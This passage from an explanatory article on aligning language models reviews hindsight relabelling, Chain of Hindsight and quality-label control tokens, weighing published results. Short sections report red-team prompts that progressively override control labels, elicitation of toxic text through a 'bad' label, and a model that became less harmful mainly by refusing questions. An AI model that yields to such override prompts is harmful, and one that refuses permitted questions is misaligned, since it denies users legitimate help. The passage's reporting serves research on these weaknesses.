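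Plain rejection sampling tied with PPO on the larger model and came within a point of it on the smaller one. RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both. Reinforce, which uses every wrong answer, did worse than RAFT++. Xiong and colleagues trace the harm to prompts on which all the sampled answers were wrong. GRPO's advantages are zero on those prompts. The previous section described this as a weakness, but in these experiments it accounted for most of GRPO's lead over Reinforce. One plausible reason is that making four wrong answers less probable doesn't show which answer should become more probable.

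RAFT, which discards failed answers, improved faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 to 200 iterations, but GRPO then overtook it. Training only on its own successes makes a model's answers more and more alike, and once they stop varying, the model stops finding new solutions.

### Hindsight experience replay

The idea of relabelling failures comes from robotics. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. A standard algorithm learns little from this except that the shot failed. But the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right. An algorithm can therefore store a second copy of the attempt, with the goal moved to where the puck went, and count that copy as a success.

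Turning a failed attempt into a training example requires a policy that takes the goal as an input, and a way to find a goal that the outcome satisfies. When the task is to move a puck, that goal is the puck's final position. Changing the goal afterwards is valid because the goal affects what the player does but not how the puck moves in response. The algorithm must also be able to learn from actions that its current policy would not choose.

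Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried relabelling on a toy problem. The policy receives a row of bits, flips one at a time, and gets a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a target. A row of 40 bits has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a policy that starts at random will almost never reach the target. A standard algorithm solved the problem for up to 13 bits, and adding relabelling raised the limit to 50. The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up an object, using only a signal for success or failure, and ran the resulting policies on a real arm.

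The relabelled goals in these tasks are specific and resemble the goals that matter, so a policy that can put a puck in fifty different places has nearly learned to put it in another. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied relabelling to goals stated in words, for an agent that moves objects, under the name "hindsight instruction relabeling". Its new instructions were also specific. For example, if the agent moved an object, the new instruction could be the name of that object.

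### Hindsight Instruction Relabeling

Zhang and colleagues gave the same name, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), to their method for language models. They treat the instruction as the goal, the question and the answer so far as the situation, and the next token as the action. Training alternates between two phases:

1. The model answers a batch of questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". A program checks the final answers.
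2. Correct answers keep that instruction. For wrong ones, the instruction becomes "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The model trains on all of them for ten passes, then returns to the first phase.

Suppose a question lists six fruits and three musical instruments and asks how many fruits there are. The model answers four times, with 7, 6, 5 and 7. Rejection sampling keeps the 6 and discards the rest. HIR stores the 6 with the first instruction and the 7, 5 and 7 with the second, which they satisfy. When the model is in use, it is given only the first instruction.

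It is not obvious why training on failed answers, paired with an instruction to answer incorrectly, should help. The examples paired with an instruction to answer correctly are the same ones that rejection sampling keeps. The failed answers raise the probability of a wrong answer when the instruction asks for one, but the next-token loss does not directly lower that probability when the instruction asks for a correct answer. A model that ignored the instruction would relearn its own mix of right and wrong answers. The failures can help only indirectly, if learning to produce errors on request also helps the model distinguish them from correct answers, or if another term in the loss forces the model to answer differently under the two instructions.

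HIR has such a term. Its full loss is

next-token loss + α × contrastive loss + β × entropy loss

with α = 1 and β = 0.001 in the experiments. Write xᵢ for a question together with its instruction, and oᵢ for the answer that belongs to it. The contrastive loss for that answer is

−log [ P(oᵢ | xᵢ) / Σₖ P(oᵢ | xₖ) ]

where the sum runs over several prompts, including the right one. Take the answer 7 and two prompts, the fruit question with the instruction to answer wrongly and the same question with the instruction to answer correctly. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.3 under both, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. This is the part of HIR that can make a wrong answer less probable when the instruction asks for a correct one. But Zhang and colleagues draw their training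 batches at random, so most of the other prompts in a batch will contain a different question, and much of what the term teaches is to tell questions apart. It also adds work. If the sum covers a whole training batch of 64, the model has to evaluate 4,096 combinations of prompt and answer instead of 64.

The entropy loss is the sum of P log P, which is lowest when the model spreads its probability over many answers. It is meant to stop the model from settling on one answer too early, which is a problem with rejection sampling.

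HIR can also relabel part of an answer, much as hindsight experience replay changes the goal for each step of an attempt. It picks a random point in the answer, moves everything before it into the prompt, and chooses the instruction to match how the remainder turns out. The model then trains only on the remainder. In a long solution, this would give feedback at many points instead of one, but the expected outputs in these experiments were often too short to divide much, such as "(A)" or "6".

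### What the BIG-bench test found

Zhang and colleagues started from FLAN-T5-large, a Google model with about 800 million parameters that had already been instruction-tuned, meaning trained with SFT on many tasks phrased as instructions. They used 12 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, including tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, and naming the shape that drawing code produces. For each task, the researchers trained a separate model on 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20%. The rejection-sampling baseline used the same code and settings as HIR but kept only correct answers. The SFT baseline trained the model on the dataset's correct answers, which the other methods could use only to check the model's own answers.

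| Task | Before training | PPO | Rejection sampling | SFT | HIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking 5 swapped objects | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 17.0 | 61.2 |
| Tracking 7 swapped objects | 6.6 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 | 42.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 9.7 | 11.0 | 66.7 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| Coloured objects | 20.0 | 30.0 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 77.8 |
| Word sorting | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 24.7 | 3.4 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 26.8 | 34.7 | 56.2 | 64.1 | 67.7 |

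The averages in the last row come from the paper's full table. HIR leads rejection sampling by about 11 points and PPO by 33. (The paper's introduction gives the two gaps in the opposite order, which makes PPO look like the stronger baseline.)

The first three rows of the table account for about three-quarters of HIR's advantage over rejection sampling, and on the other nine tasks the average gap is only 4 points. HIR's lead over SFT comes entirely from the first two rows. SFT learned essentially nothing on those two tasks, where random guessing among five or seven objects would score about 20% and 14%. On the remaining ten tasks, SFT averages 73.9 and HIR 70.8.

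The tracking results are also erratic. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, FLAN-T5-base, it scored 68.3 with seven objects and 36.8 with five. It is unclear why the model did so much better on the harder seven-object task, or why it beat the larger model there by 26 points. Each task has only one reported score, so chance variation between training runs could explain much of the pattern.

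Word sorting is the clearest test of whether a model can learn from failed answers, because almost every answer fails. HIR had plenty of wrong answers to train on and rejection sampling had almost no correct ones, yet both scored 3.4. Learning that one order of a list of words is wrong is nearly useless, because a huge number of other wrong orders remain. A wrong answer is more informative in multiple choice, the format of ten of the 12 tasks, where ruling out one of three options leaves only two.

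### How simple is HIR?

Zhang and colleagues present HIR as an alternative to a complex reinforcement learning pipeline, but its two added loss terms have weights that someone has to choose. The method also uses label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence in each token. On three tasks they removed one part at a time:

| Version | Geometric shapes | Tracking 3 objects | Logical deduction, 3 objects |
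|---|---|---|---|
| Full HIR | 90.3 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Without relabelling of partial answers | 86.1 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| Without the entropy term | 47.2 | 100.0 | 48.3 |
| Without label smoothing | 84.7 | 100.0 | 23.3 |

Removing the entropy term lowers the average score across the three tasks by 29 points. Discarding all the failures, as the rejection-sampling baseline does, lowers it by 13. This suggests that the techniques that keep the model's answers varied contribute more than the relabelling that gives the method its name. Without label smoothing, one score falls below the 33.3 that the model had before training. The ablation does not test the contrastive term, which arguably makes the most direct use of failures, so that term's contribution remains unknown.

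The PPO baseline was weak. It gained at most two points on seven of the 12 tasks, including one where it lost six. Zhang and colleagues tried 16 combinations of learning rate and KL penalty on one task, then used the best combination for all 12. The best learning rate, 0.0001, was the lowest they tried, so a lower one might have done better. Xiong and colleagues usually used a rate a hundred times lower, though for other models. The PPO runs also trained only two layers of the network, a restriction not listed among the settings for HIR.

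The experiments used only two instructions, one of which nobody would use in practice, and no human feedback, so they are limited evidence for the better instruction following claimed in the paper's title. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if a reward model supplied the feedback, the new instruction could state the result, for example by asking for an answer that scores higher than about 75% of those in the training data. This is close to training with control tokens, the subject of the next section.

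### Chain of Hindsight

The other Berkeley method does use human judgements. In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) start with pairs of answers in which a person has chosen the better one, the same data a reward model would learn from. They put both answers into a single text. In one example, the text starts with a question about explaining neural networks to a six-year-old, followed by "Bad:" and the worse answer, then "Good:" and the better answer. The model trains on this text with the next-token loss. To get a good answer later, they give the model the user's question followed by "Good:".

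HIR shows the model one answer at a time. In Chain of Hindsight the model has the worse answer in front of it while it predicts the better one, so it can learn what changes between them. Liu and colleagues describe HIR as the special case in which the chain has a length of one, and object to its combination of three losses. Their own loss is the one used in SFT. It leaves out the labels as well as the question, so that the model doesn't learn to write "Bad:" and "Good:" itself. (The paper's formula covers both answers, while the description of training mentions an average over the last one only.)

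The labels come from about two dozen templates, such as "a bad summary is" followed by "a better summary is". Some templates put the better answer first, which matters because the prompt contains no bad answer to improve on when the model is in use.

When both answers are in one text, the model can predict the second largely by copying from the first, because the two often share much of their wording. Liu and colleagues therefore hide a random 0% to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. To preserve the model's general abilities, they also mix in ordinary pretraining text, much as InstructGPT did, using four pretraining examples for every feedback example. The loss stays close to the pretraining loss, but the method still needs these extra parts. The texts are also longer than in SFT, so training takes more compute.

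The main experiment trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and tested it on summarising Reddit posts. Seventy-five hired people compared its summaries with those of the same model trained in other ways. Conditional SFT, in the third row below, puts a label before a single answer.

| Compared with | Preferred Chain of Hindsight | Preferred the other | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J without alignment | 57.5% | 19.9% | 22.6% |
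| SFT | 44.0% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Conditional SFT | 42.3% | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| RLHF with PPO | 45.3% | 30.8% | 24.0% |

These figures are averages over accuracy, coherence and coverage. Chain of Hindsight did best against RLHF on coverage (49.2% to 28.9%) and had a much smaller lead on accuracy (38.7% to 31.8%). On dialogues, raters preferred it to RLHF by 36.9% to 23.4%, and the rest were ties.

Liu and colleagues trained the RLHF baseline themselves and report tuning it for the best possible results, but their table gives reason to doubt that they succeeded. Chain of Hindsight beat RLHF by 14.5 points and plain SFT by 15.8, so the reward model and PPO seem to have added almost nothing to SFT. InstructGPT's raters, by contrast, clearly preferred the PPO model to the SFT model. The model and task were different, but a well-trained RLHF baseline should have had a larger lead over SFT.

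The comparison with conditional SFT is more convincing, because that method is equally easy to train. It suggests that seeing two answers together helps more than seeing one with a label. Varying the wording seems to matter less. When Liu and colleagues compared the full method with a version that used only plain good and bad labels, raters called 74.3% of the comparisons a tie, preferred the full method in 15.1%, and preferred the plain version in 10.6%.

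When asked to improve on a summary it had just written, the Chain of Hindsight model also did so twice in a row, while the RLHF model failed to. One would expect this from a model trained on thousands of texts in which a better version follows a worse one. However, the smaller models tested did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with SFT, and its advantage appeared only as the models grew.

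### An independent test

A few months later, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) used Chain of Hindsight as a baseline in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*. They trained LLaMA-7B with several methods on Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored the answers with a reward model not used in training, and measured BLEU, the overlap in wording with a reference answer.

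| Method | Average reward | Reward on harmlessness prompts | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B before training | 38.9 | 51.2 | 13.1 |
| SFT | 48.8 | 56.0 | 21.8 |
| RLHF | 48.9 | 55.1 | 21.2 |
| Chain of Hindsight | 45.0 | 45.5 | 24.1 |
| DPO | 52.8 | 54.4 | 22.6 |

Chain of Hindsight has the lowest reward of any trained model in the table, and it stayed last among them when Song and colleagues added answers from stronger models to the data. With answers from ChatGPT, for example, it scored 55.6, against 58.7 for RLHF and 64.1 for DPO. The earlier doubts apply here too, because Song and colleagues were promoting their own method and had no particular reason to get the best out of this one. They also scored the answers with a reward model rather than human judges.

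On harmlessness prompts, Chain of Hindsight was 10 points behind SFT and scored lower than the model had before training. The gap was much smaller on helpfulness prompts, where it was within two points of SFT on two of the three sets and 2.3 points behind on the third. A likely explanation is that the method trains on the bad answers too. Learning to write a clumsy summary does little damage, but in a harmlessness dataset the bad answer may be the harmful one. If the label fails to keep the two kinds apart, the model will produce some of what it learned under "Bad:" when it is given "Good:". The high BLEU score fits this explanation, because it shows that the model learned to reproduce the dataset's wording without learning which answers people preferred.

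### Instructions that fit the failure better

The new instruction in HIR describes a failure only as a wrong answer, which gives much less information than moving the hockey net does. Later work has tried to restore that precision.

*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from HIR's, deals with requests that have several requirements. Suppose a user asks for a two-paragraph critique, all in capital letters, with a label on each paragraph, and the model leaves out the labels. The method deletes the label requirement and keeps the answer, which now meets the whole instruction. The model learns to meet the other two requirements, and comparing the original instruction with the shortened one shows it which requirement it missed.

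For each request the model writes six answers, and the method replays two of the failures. Early in training it favours failures that the model was uncertain about, and later it favours those that met more of the requirements. Simple rules check requirements such as length, and the large language model DeepSeek-V3.1 judges requirements about style or content. The table shows how often the answers met every requirement, averaged over seven benchmarks in the paper.

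| Model | Before | SFT on GPT-5's answers | RL with partial credit | RL with random replay | RL with selected replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8% | 47.3% | 51.4% | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 54.6% | 58.3% | 60.9% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 61.6% | 66.6% | 68.0% | 69.0% |

The baseline in the fourth column is much stronger than the one HIR was compared with, since it already gives credit for each requirement that an answer meets. Relabelled failures still add between 2.4 and 3.6 points, though replaying randomly chosen failures gives at least half of that gain. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain could reflect quirks in how it judges.

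This is better evidence for relabelling than the BIG-bench results, but it is not evidence for the next-token objective, because Zhang, Yao and colleagues train with a clipped reinforcement learning loss on both the original and the relabelled answers. With such a loss, the algorithm has to correct for a mismatch, which *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes for robots. The policy produced the failed attempt while following one instruction, but the update treats it as an attempt at another. In the language-model version, the clipping ratio divides the answer's current probability under the new instruction by its old probability under the original one, so training clips more tokens than usual and learns from fewer of them.

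More precise instructions also need a more capable judge. A program can tell that an answer is wrong, but it usually cannot work out which instruction the answer would have satisfied. *AgentHER* (2026) relabels the failed runs of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. An agent that fails to book the cheapest flight may still have found out what it costs, so the run can serve as an example of looking up a price. The method accepts a new goal only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in it and two language-model judges are both confident that the run achieves it. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* brings the idea back to robotics, using a vision-language model to examine a failed attempt and propose an instruction the robot did carry out. A separate query then checks the proposal, to avoid rewarding the robot for something it never did. If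 the result is "unsure", the attempt receives little or no reward.

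## Can quality labels in the text replace a reward model?

A control token is a short label in the text, such as "good" or "bad". Control tokens work with a much simpler judge than precisely relabelled instructions do, and they are easy enough to produce that a developer can attach one to every sentence of a pretraining corpus.

### How a control token works

A classifier or program scores each piece of text, and the developer puts a label based on the score, such as "good", in front of the text. The model trains on the labelled text with the next-token loss, so it learns what tends to follow each label. To get good text later, the developer starts the model's output with the "good" label.

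A model without labels has to guess what kind of text it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write its prediction as a sum over the possible kinds, which here are good and bad:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(next token | text so far, label) × P(label | text so far)

Suppose the text so far is a heated online argument, and its tone makes the next sentence 60% likely to be bad. An insult has a probability of 0.50 in a bad sentence and 0.01 in a good one. An ordinary model then gives the insult a probability of 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.30, while a model given the label "good" gives it 0.01. The 60% depends on the prompt, so a hostile prompt can make an ordinary model produce hostile text. In theory, a model given the label no longer has to guess the next sentence's quality from the prompt.

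The main model learns the quality labels itself, and no other network runs while it generates text. In GeDi, a separate steering model learns the labels.

### What earlier systems conditioned on

CTRL, a language model from 2019, conditions on control codes that indicate where a text came from. Castillo and colleagues say these codes come from information such as web addresses and the names of Reddit forums. The codes let a user choose a style, but Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* that nobody used them to align the model with users' preferences.

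Decision Transformer (2021), a reinforcement learning method, learns from recorded sequences of rewards, situations and actions, then picks the action likely to accompany a high reward. Quark (2022) applies this idea to a language model's own answers. It sorts them by reward into groups, gives each group a new token, and prompts the model with the best group's token. SteerLM (2023) writes numerical scores for qualities such as helpfulness into the text.

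These systems either used labels unrelated to quality or added quality labels after pretraining. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) added quality labels during pretraining and compared this with four other ways of using the same scores.

### Five objectives for pretraining

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. The three separate aims were to avoid toxic text, to avoid personal data such as names and email addresses, and to write Python code that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide. For each aim, they used a different tool to give each sentence (or line of code) s a reward R(s). The tools were an existing toxicity classifier, a detector of personal data and a style checker. For toxicity, R(s) was minus the classifier's probability that the sentence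 was toxic.

For control tokens, the loss on a document with n sentences is

−log P(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, … cₙ, sₙ)

where the label cᵢ is "good" if R(sᵢ) is at least a threshold t, and "bad" otherwise. Labelling every sentence worked much better than labelling whole documents. The researchers also tended to set strict thresholds, with only about the safest 5% of sentences counted as good.

Filtering drops bad documents. The loss on a document x is

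−log P(x) if the average of R(sᵢ) over the document is above t, and 0 otherwise

To keep the amount of training equal, the filtered model made several passes over the documents that were left.

Unlikelihood training uses the normal loss on good sentences and pushes down the probability of every token in bad ones:

−Σ log P(sᵢ | earlier text) − α Σ log(1 − P(token | earlier text))

The first sum covers sentences with rewards above t, and the second covers every token in the remaining sentences. If a token in a bad sentence has a probability of 0.5, its term is 0.69 (before multiplying by α), and lowering the probability to 0.1 reduces the term to 0.11. But most words in an insult are ordinary ones like "you" and "are", and the loss lowers their probabilities too.

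The other two objectives weight the normal loss. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's loss by exp(R(sᵢ)/β). With toxicity rewards between −1 and 0 and β = 1, the most toxic sentence counts 37% as much as the cleanest. A smaller β widens the gap, but the weight is always positive, so the model never learns to avoid a sentence. Advantage-weighted regression subtracts a predicted reward from R(sᵢ) before computing the weight. The critic that predicts this reward shares every layer except the last with the language model, so this objective adds only a small output layer.

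| Objective | What it does with bad text | Unwanted output | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control tokens | Labels it | Large fall on all three tasks | About equal to ordinary pretraining on language tests, worse at working code |
| Filtering | Discards whole documents | Best or second best on every task | Mixed |
| Unlikelihood | Makes its tokens less probable | Large fall for toxicity, small for the rest | Very poor on a language test after toxicity training; worst at code |
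| Reward weighting (both kinds) | Gives it less weight | Small fall | Clear losses |

The average toxicity score of 4,096 samples was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with control tokens. The score with control tokens was still falling when training ended. The model trained with control tokens was also slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, so learning to avoid toxic text had not reduced its general ability much.

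Korbak and colleagues name two cases where another objective did better. Unlikelihood held up best when an adversary tried to provoke toxic text, and filtering produced code that passed more tests. Their results also show a third case, in which filtering led to fewer style violations. On code, filtering did worst on the paper's main measure of ability, the KL divergence from a much larger OpenAI model, but best on whether the programs worked. This suggests that the divergence partly measures resemblance to the larger model, which isn't the same as skill.

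Two other problems are more serious. The classifier that labelled the training text also scored the output, so a model could improve its score by learning what the classifier misses. The paper also has no RLHF baseline. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse than their supervised methods. The experiment shows that labels beat several simple uses of a reward score, but it gives little evidence of how they compare with well-tuned PPO.

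### Labels early or late

Korbak and colleagues also tested adding labels partway through training. They took models trained without labels on 50% or 90% of the data and added labels for the rest, about 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens. On all three tasks, both models did worse than the one trained with labels throughout. For personal data, where the paper gives exact scores, the fully labelled model scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 with labels on the last 1.6 billion tokens and 0.0023 with labels on the last 330 million.

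They argue that learning good behaviour from the outset is better than learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. That may be right, but the fully labelled model had also seen two to ten times as many labels, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of early labels from the benefit of more labels.

### Reward scores in the prompt, compared with PPO

Developers can also use labels after pretraining, as a direct alternative to PPO. In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) did this with an 8-billion-parameter model at Nvidia. A reward model scored about 100,000 existing answers. The researchers then tried filtering, reward weighting and a reward prompt, which writes the score as a number just before the answer. When generating new answers, they set the score in the prompt to 5.0, although most training answers scored between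 −2.5 and 2.5.

| Method | Average GPT-4 rating (out of 10) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.45 | Not reported |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward weighting | 5.62 | 64 |
| Reward prompt | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

The reward prompt tied with PPO overall, and the two also tied in a human ranking. Each did better on one of the two sets of questions. There were only 160 questions in total, and the people ranking the answers judged content, clarity and tone but not whether the answers were true. The reported difference in GPU hours is probably also too large, since Hu and colleagues had not fully optimised their PPO system.

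Reward weighting also did badly here, ending below plain SFT. When asked whether job creation or technological progress should come first, the reward-weighted model output only "Technological progress".

In this experiment the labels replaced PPO, along with its critic and reference model, but the reward model still had to score every answer before training could start.

### Labels made of words

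Quark's labels are new tokens, so the model has to learn from scratch what each one means. ALT, from Abadal Lloret and colleagues, instead uses ordinary words, and the model has already learned roughly what these mean in pretraining. The labels run from "very toxic" to "nontoxic" for toxicity, and from "Horrible" to "Excellent" for summaries.

Both methods train online. The model writes answers, a judge labels them, and the model trains on the labelled answers. In the next round, the model writes new answers conditioned on the best label. The judge therefore has to stay available until training ends, though it doesn't have to be in memory at the same time as the model. The loss is the next-token loss plus a term that keeps the answers varied. For toxicity, ALT also needed a KL penalty, which requires a reference model, to stop GPT-2 Large from writing nontoxic gibberish.

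The toxicity test is the one used for DExperts, with 25 continuations of each opening:

| Method | Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Openings with at least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% |
| Quark, as first published | 0.196 | 3.5% |
| Quark, scored again | 0.148 | 1.8% |
| ALT | 0.082 | 0.4% |

Abadal Lloret and colleagues report that ALT cut toxicity by 62% compared with PPO. But the PPO figure comes from an earlier paper, and Perspective API, the classifier used for all these scores, had changed since then. Rescoring the same Quark model lowered its measured toxicity by a quarter. The fair comparison is with Quark's new score. ALT's toxicity is 45% lower than that, which is still a large gain from changing the labels into words.

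When the methods were used to train a 6-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose ALT's summaries over PPO's 50% of the time and Quark's over PPO's 36% of the time. ALT used about 19,000 training prompts and PPO used 116,000, but ALT sampled 96 summaries per prompt, so it didn't necessarily use less computation.

For dialogue, GPT-3.5 chose among four labels, such as "Harmless and very helpful". A model trained with these labels became both less harmful and more helpful. A SteerLM-style version, trained with the same judgements written as numbers, became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing questions. But when GPT-3.5 wrote free-form comments on summaries instead of picking a label, the model was no better than after SFT. One reason may be that GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary.

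### Has the pretraining result held up at larger scale?

Quality labels can only partly replace a reward model. In later studies with larger models, labels in pretraining also helped, but these studies either combined the labels with other changes or measured something other than alignment.

Google used control tokens to reduce toxicity in PaLM 2 (2023), a much larger model. Korbak and colleagues mention that labelling only a fraction of its data gave good results, but *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open pretraining corpus, notes that Google did not publish enough detail about the method.

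Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as in the 2023 experiment. They also used labels differently, putting a warning tag only in unsafe text, at random positions amounting to 5% of its length. Instead of prompting the model for "good" text, they used the model as its own safety classifier in a search procedure called SafeBeam. SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations during generation and, at every step, discards the half most likely, according to the model's predictions, to be followed by the warning tag.

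They also changed the data in other ways. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after safety training and then harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training.

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus unsafe text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
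| The same, plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags and SafeBeam | About 8% |

The last step, from 20% to about 8%, is the best available estimate of what the tags contributed, although it also includes the effect of changing how the model generates text. Maini and colleagues also report about 30% for a model trained with the tags only in fine-tuning, and conclude that the tags have to come early. But they describe that model's pretraining as standard, so it seems to have lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral education as well. The difference between 30% and 8% is therefore weaker evidence for early labels than it first appears.

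The second row shows a more surprising result: removing unsafe text made the model comply with harmful requests more often, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise them. Li, Chen and colleagues found something similar with one-billion-parameter models in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). More toxic text in pretraining made the base model more toxic but also gave it a cleaner internal representation of toxicity, which made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards. Both results favour labelling bad text over deleting it.

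Whether labels should be present from the start is less clear. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same data changes and model size, and introduced the changes after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token run. Before the changes began, the model trained only on safe text. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% generally gave the safest model. With ordinary sampling, the base and chat models were safest when the changes began at 20% or 60%. A later start also gave better protection against automatically optimised jailbreaks, even with SafeBeam. Starting earlier therefore helps mainly when the developer uses the label during generation, and even then not always.

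The largest tests of quality labels measured ability. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate documents for qualities such as expertise and accuracy, and put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", in front of each. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch this way averaged 48.7% on eight benchmarks, against 43.1% without labels, though only a small part of its data was labelled. When they continued training a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 12 trillion tokens, labels raised its score on a coding test from 55.2% to 65.8%. Labels also improved most other results at that scale, but one coding score fell by 4.7 points after 18 trillion tokens.

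In their early-checkpoint tests, a model trained with labels did about as well as an ordinary one when it got no label at test time, so the gain came from asking for quality in the prompt. Replacing the five labels with written critiques raised the average further in one comparison, from 53.1% to 55.7%, so ALT may have failed with free-form comments more because of GPT-3.5 than because of the idea itself.

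Even labels that don't measure quality can help. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting each document's web address before its text made pretraining up to 33% faster, and that suitable addresses in the prompt reduced harmful output. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores sped up training more than coarse ones. But *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) cites work in which such labels helped only when the prompt was long enough to reveal what kind of text it was.

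### Can the rest of the prompt override the label?

A control token is text that the model reads along with everything else. Over ten rounds, Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT write prompts meant to provoke bad output, with each round building on the prompts that had worked best. The labelled model did much better than the ordinary one throughout on toxicity and personal data, by up to a factor of ten. But its scores kept getting worse from round to round, with no sign of levelling off.

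Castillo and colleagues tried to fix this by moving the labels out of the text. Their 3-billion-parameter model, MANCELLE-3B, has 844 labels for features of the passage it is about to generate. A separate encoder processes the labels, and the text cannot alter the encoder's output. When an automated attacker added text to the prompt to cancel the steering, MANCELLE-3B kept 92% of its steering strength, while a similar-sized model that had learned SteerLM-style labels in its prompt kept 73%. That model was trained on the labels only during fine-tuning, so part of the gap may come from timing. The encoder is also as deep and wide as the main network, so this protection comes from adding a network, which control tokens were supposed to avoid.

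### A classifier still has to label the text

One objection to control tokens is that they only move the reward model to an earlier stage. But a developer can discard the classifier before offline training begins, as in rejection sampling, and reuse its labels in many training runs.

How much computation this saves depends on the classifier's size. Cui and colleagues use the usual estimate that reading a token takes a third as much computation per parameter as training on it. The toxicity classifier of 2023 had 124 million parameters, as many as the language model, so labelling would have added about a third to the computation used for training. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the same classifier would add about 0.3%. Richer labels take more computation. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to train MANCELLE-3B without repeating any would take about half as much computation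 as the pretraining.

The classifier's mistakes stay in the labels after the classifier is gone. The reply about cost is a good one, but it doesn't address this problem. If the classifier marks polite bigotry as "good", the model learns to produce polite bigotry when given the "good" label. The labels also stay the same while the model changes. Cui and colleagues note that distinctions useful early in training may become less so as the model improves, and suggest relabelling the data periodically.

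### What if someone asks for the bad label?

A model that has learned what "bad" means can write bad text on request. Given the bad label, the model in the 2023 pretraining experiment tended to write toxic text, though not always, because the strict threshold had put many harmless sentences under "bad". The low end of a scale can also mean something unexpected. When Hu and colleagues asked their model for time management advice with a score of −5, it responded with a request for Python code.

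A control token makes it easier to get bad text from a model, but an ordinary base model can already produce bad text without one. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can stop users from entering the token. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025), which uses tokens to switch between safety policies, recommends guarding them like a system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). In its tests, an invalid token left the model in its safe mode.

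None of this works once the weights are public. The developer could delete the "bad" token from the vocabulary before release, but the rest of the network would still contain what the model learned from text marked with it, and a little fine-tuning might recover that. ALT has no special token to delete, because its label "very toxic" is made of ordinary words.

How much this matters depends on the kind of bad text. Anyone can write an insult, so a model that can be made to write one does limited harm. With instructions for making a weapon, the knowledge itself is dangerous, and labeling the text leaves that knowledge in the model. Filtering out such text has an advantage that the toxicity experiments don't measure. Castillo and colleagues cite work that removed such knowledge from the pretraining data to make it harder to restore by fine-tuning.

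## When does asking for good feedback amount to maximising reward?

A model trained with control tokens writes good text because the prompt asks for it, whereas RLHF trains a model to produce text with higher reward. For an ideal learner, training with control tokens and then prompting for good text solves a particular version of the RLHF problem.

### Bayes' rule and the chance of praise

Suppose a model answers a prompt x, and a judge either praises the answer or doesn't. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and p(good | x, y) the chance that the judge praises it. This chance can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because judges disagree with each other and with themselves. Bayes' rule then gives the share of each answer among the praised ones:

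P(y | x, good) = π₀(y | x) × p(good | x, y) / P(good | x)

The denominator is the chance of praise for that prompt, averaged over everything the model might write. So each answer's new probability is its original probability times its own chance of praise, divided by that average.

Take a prompt with three possible answers (the numbers are made up):

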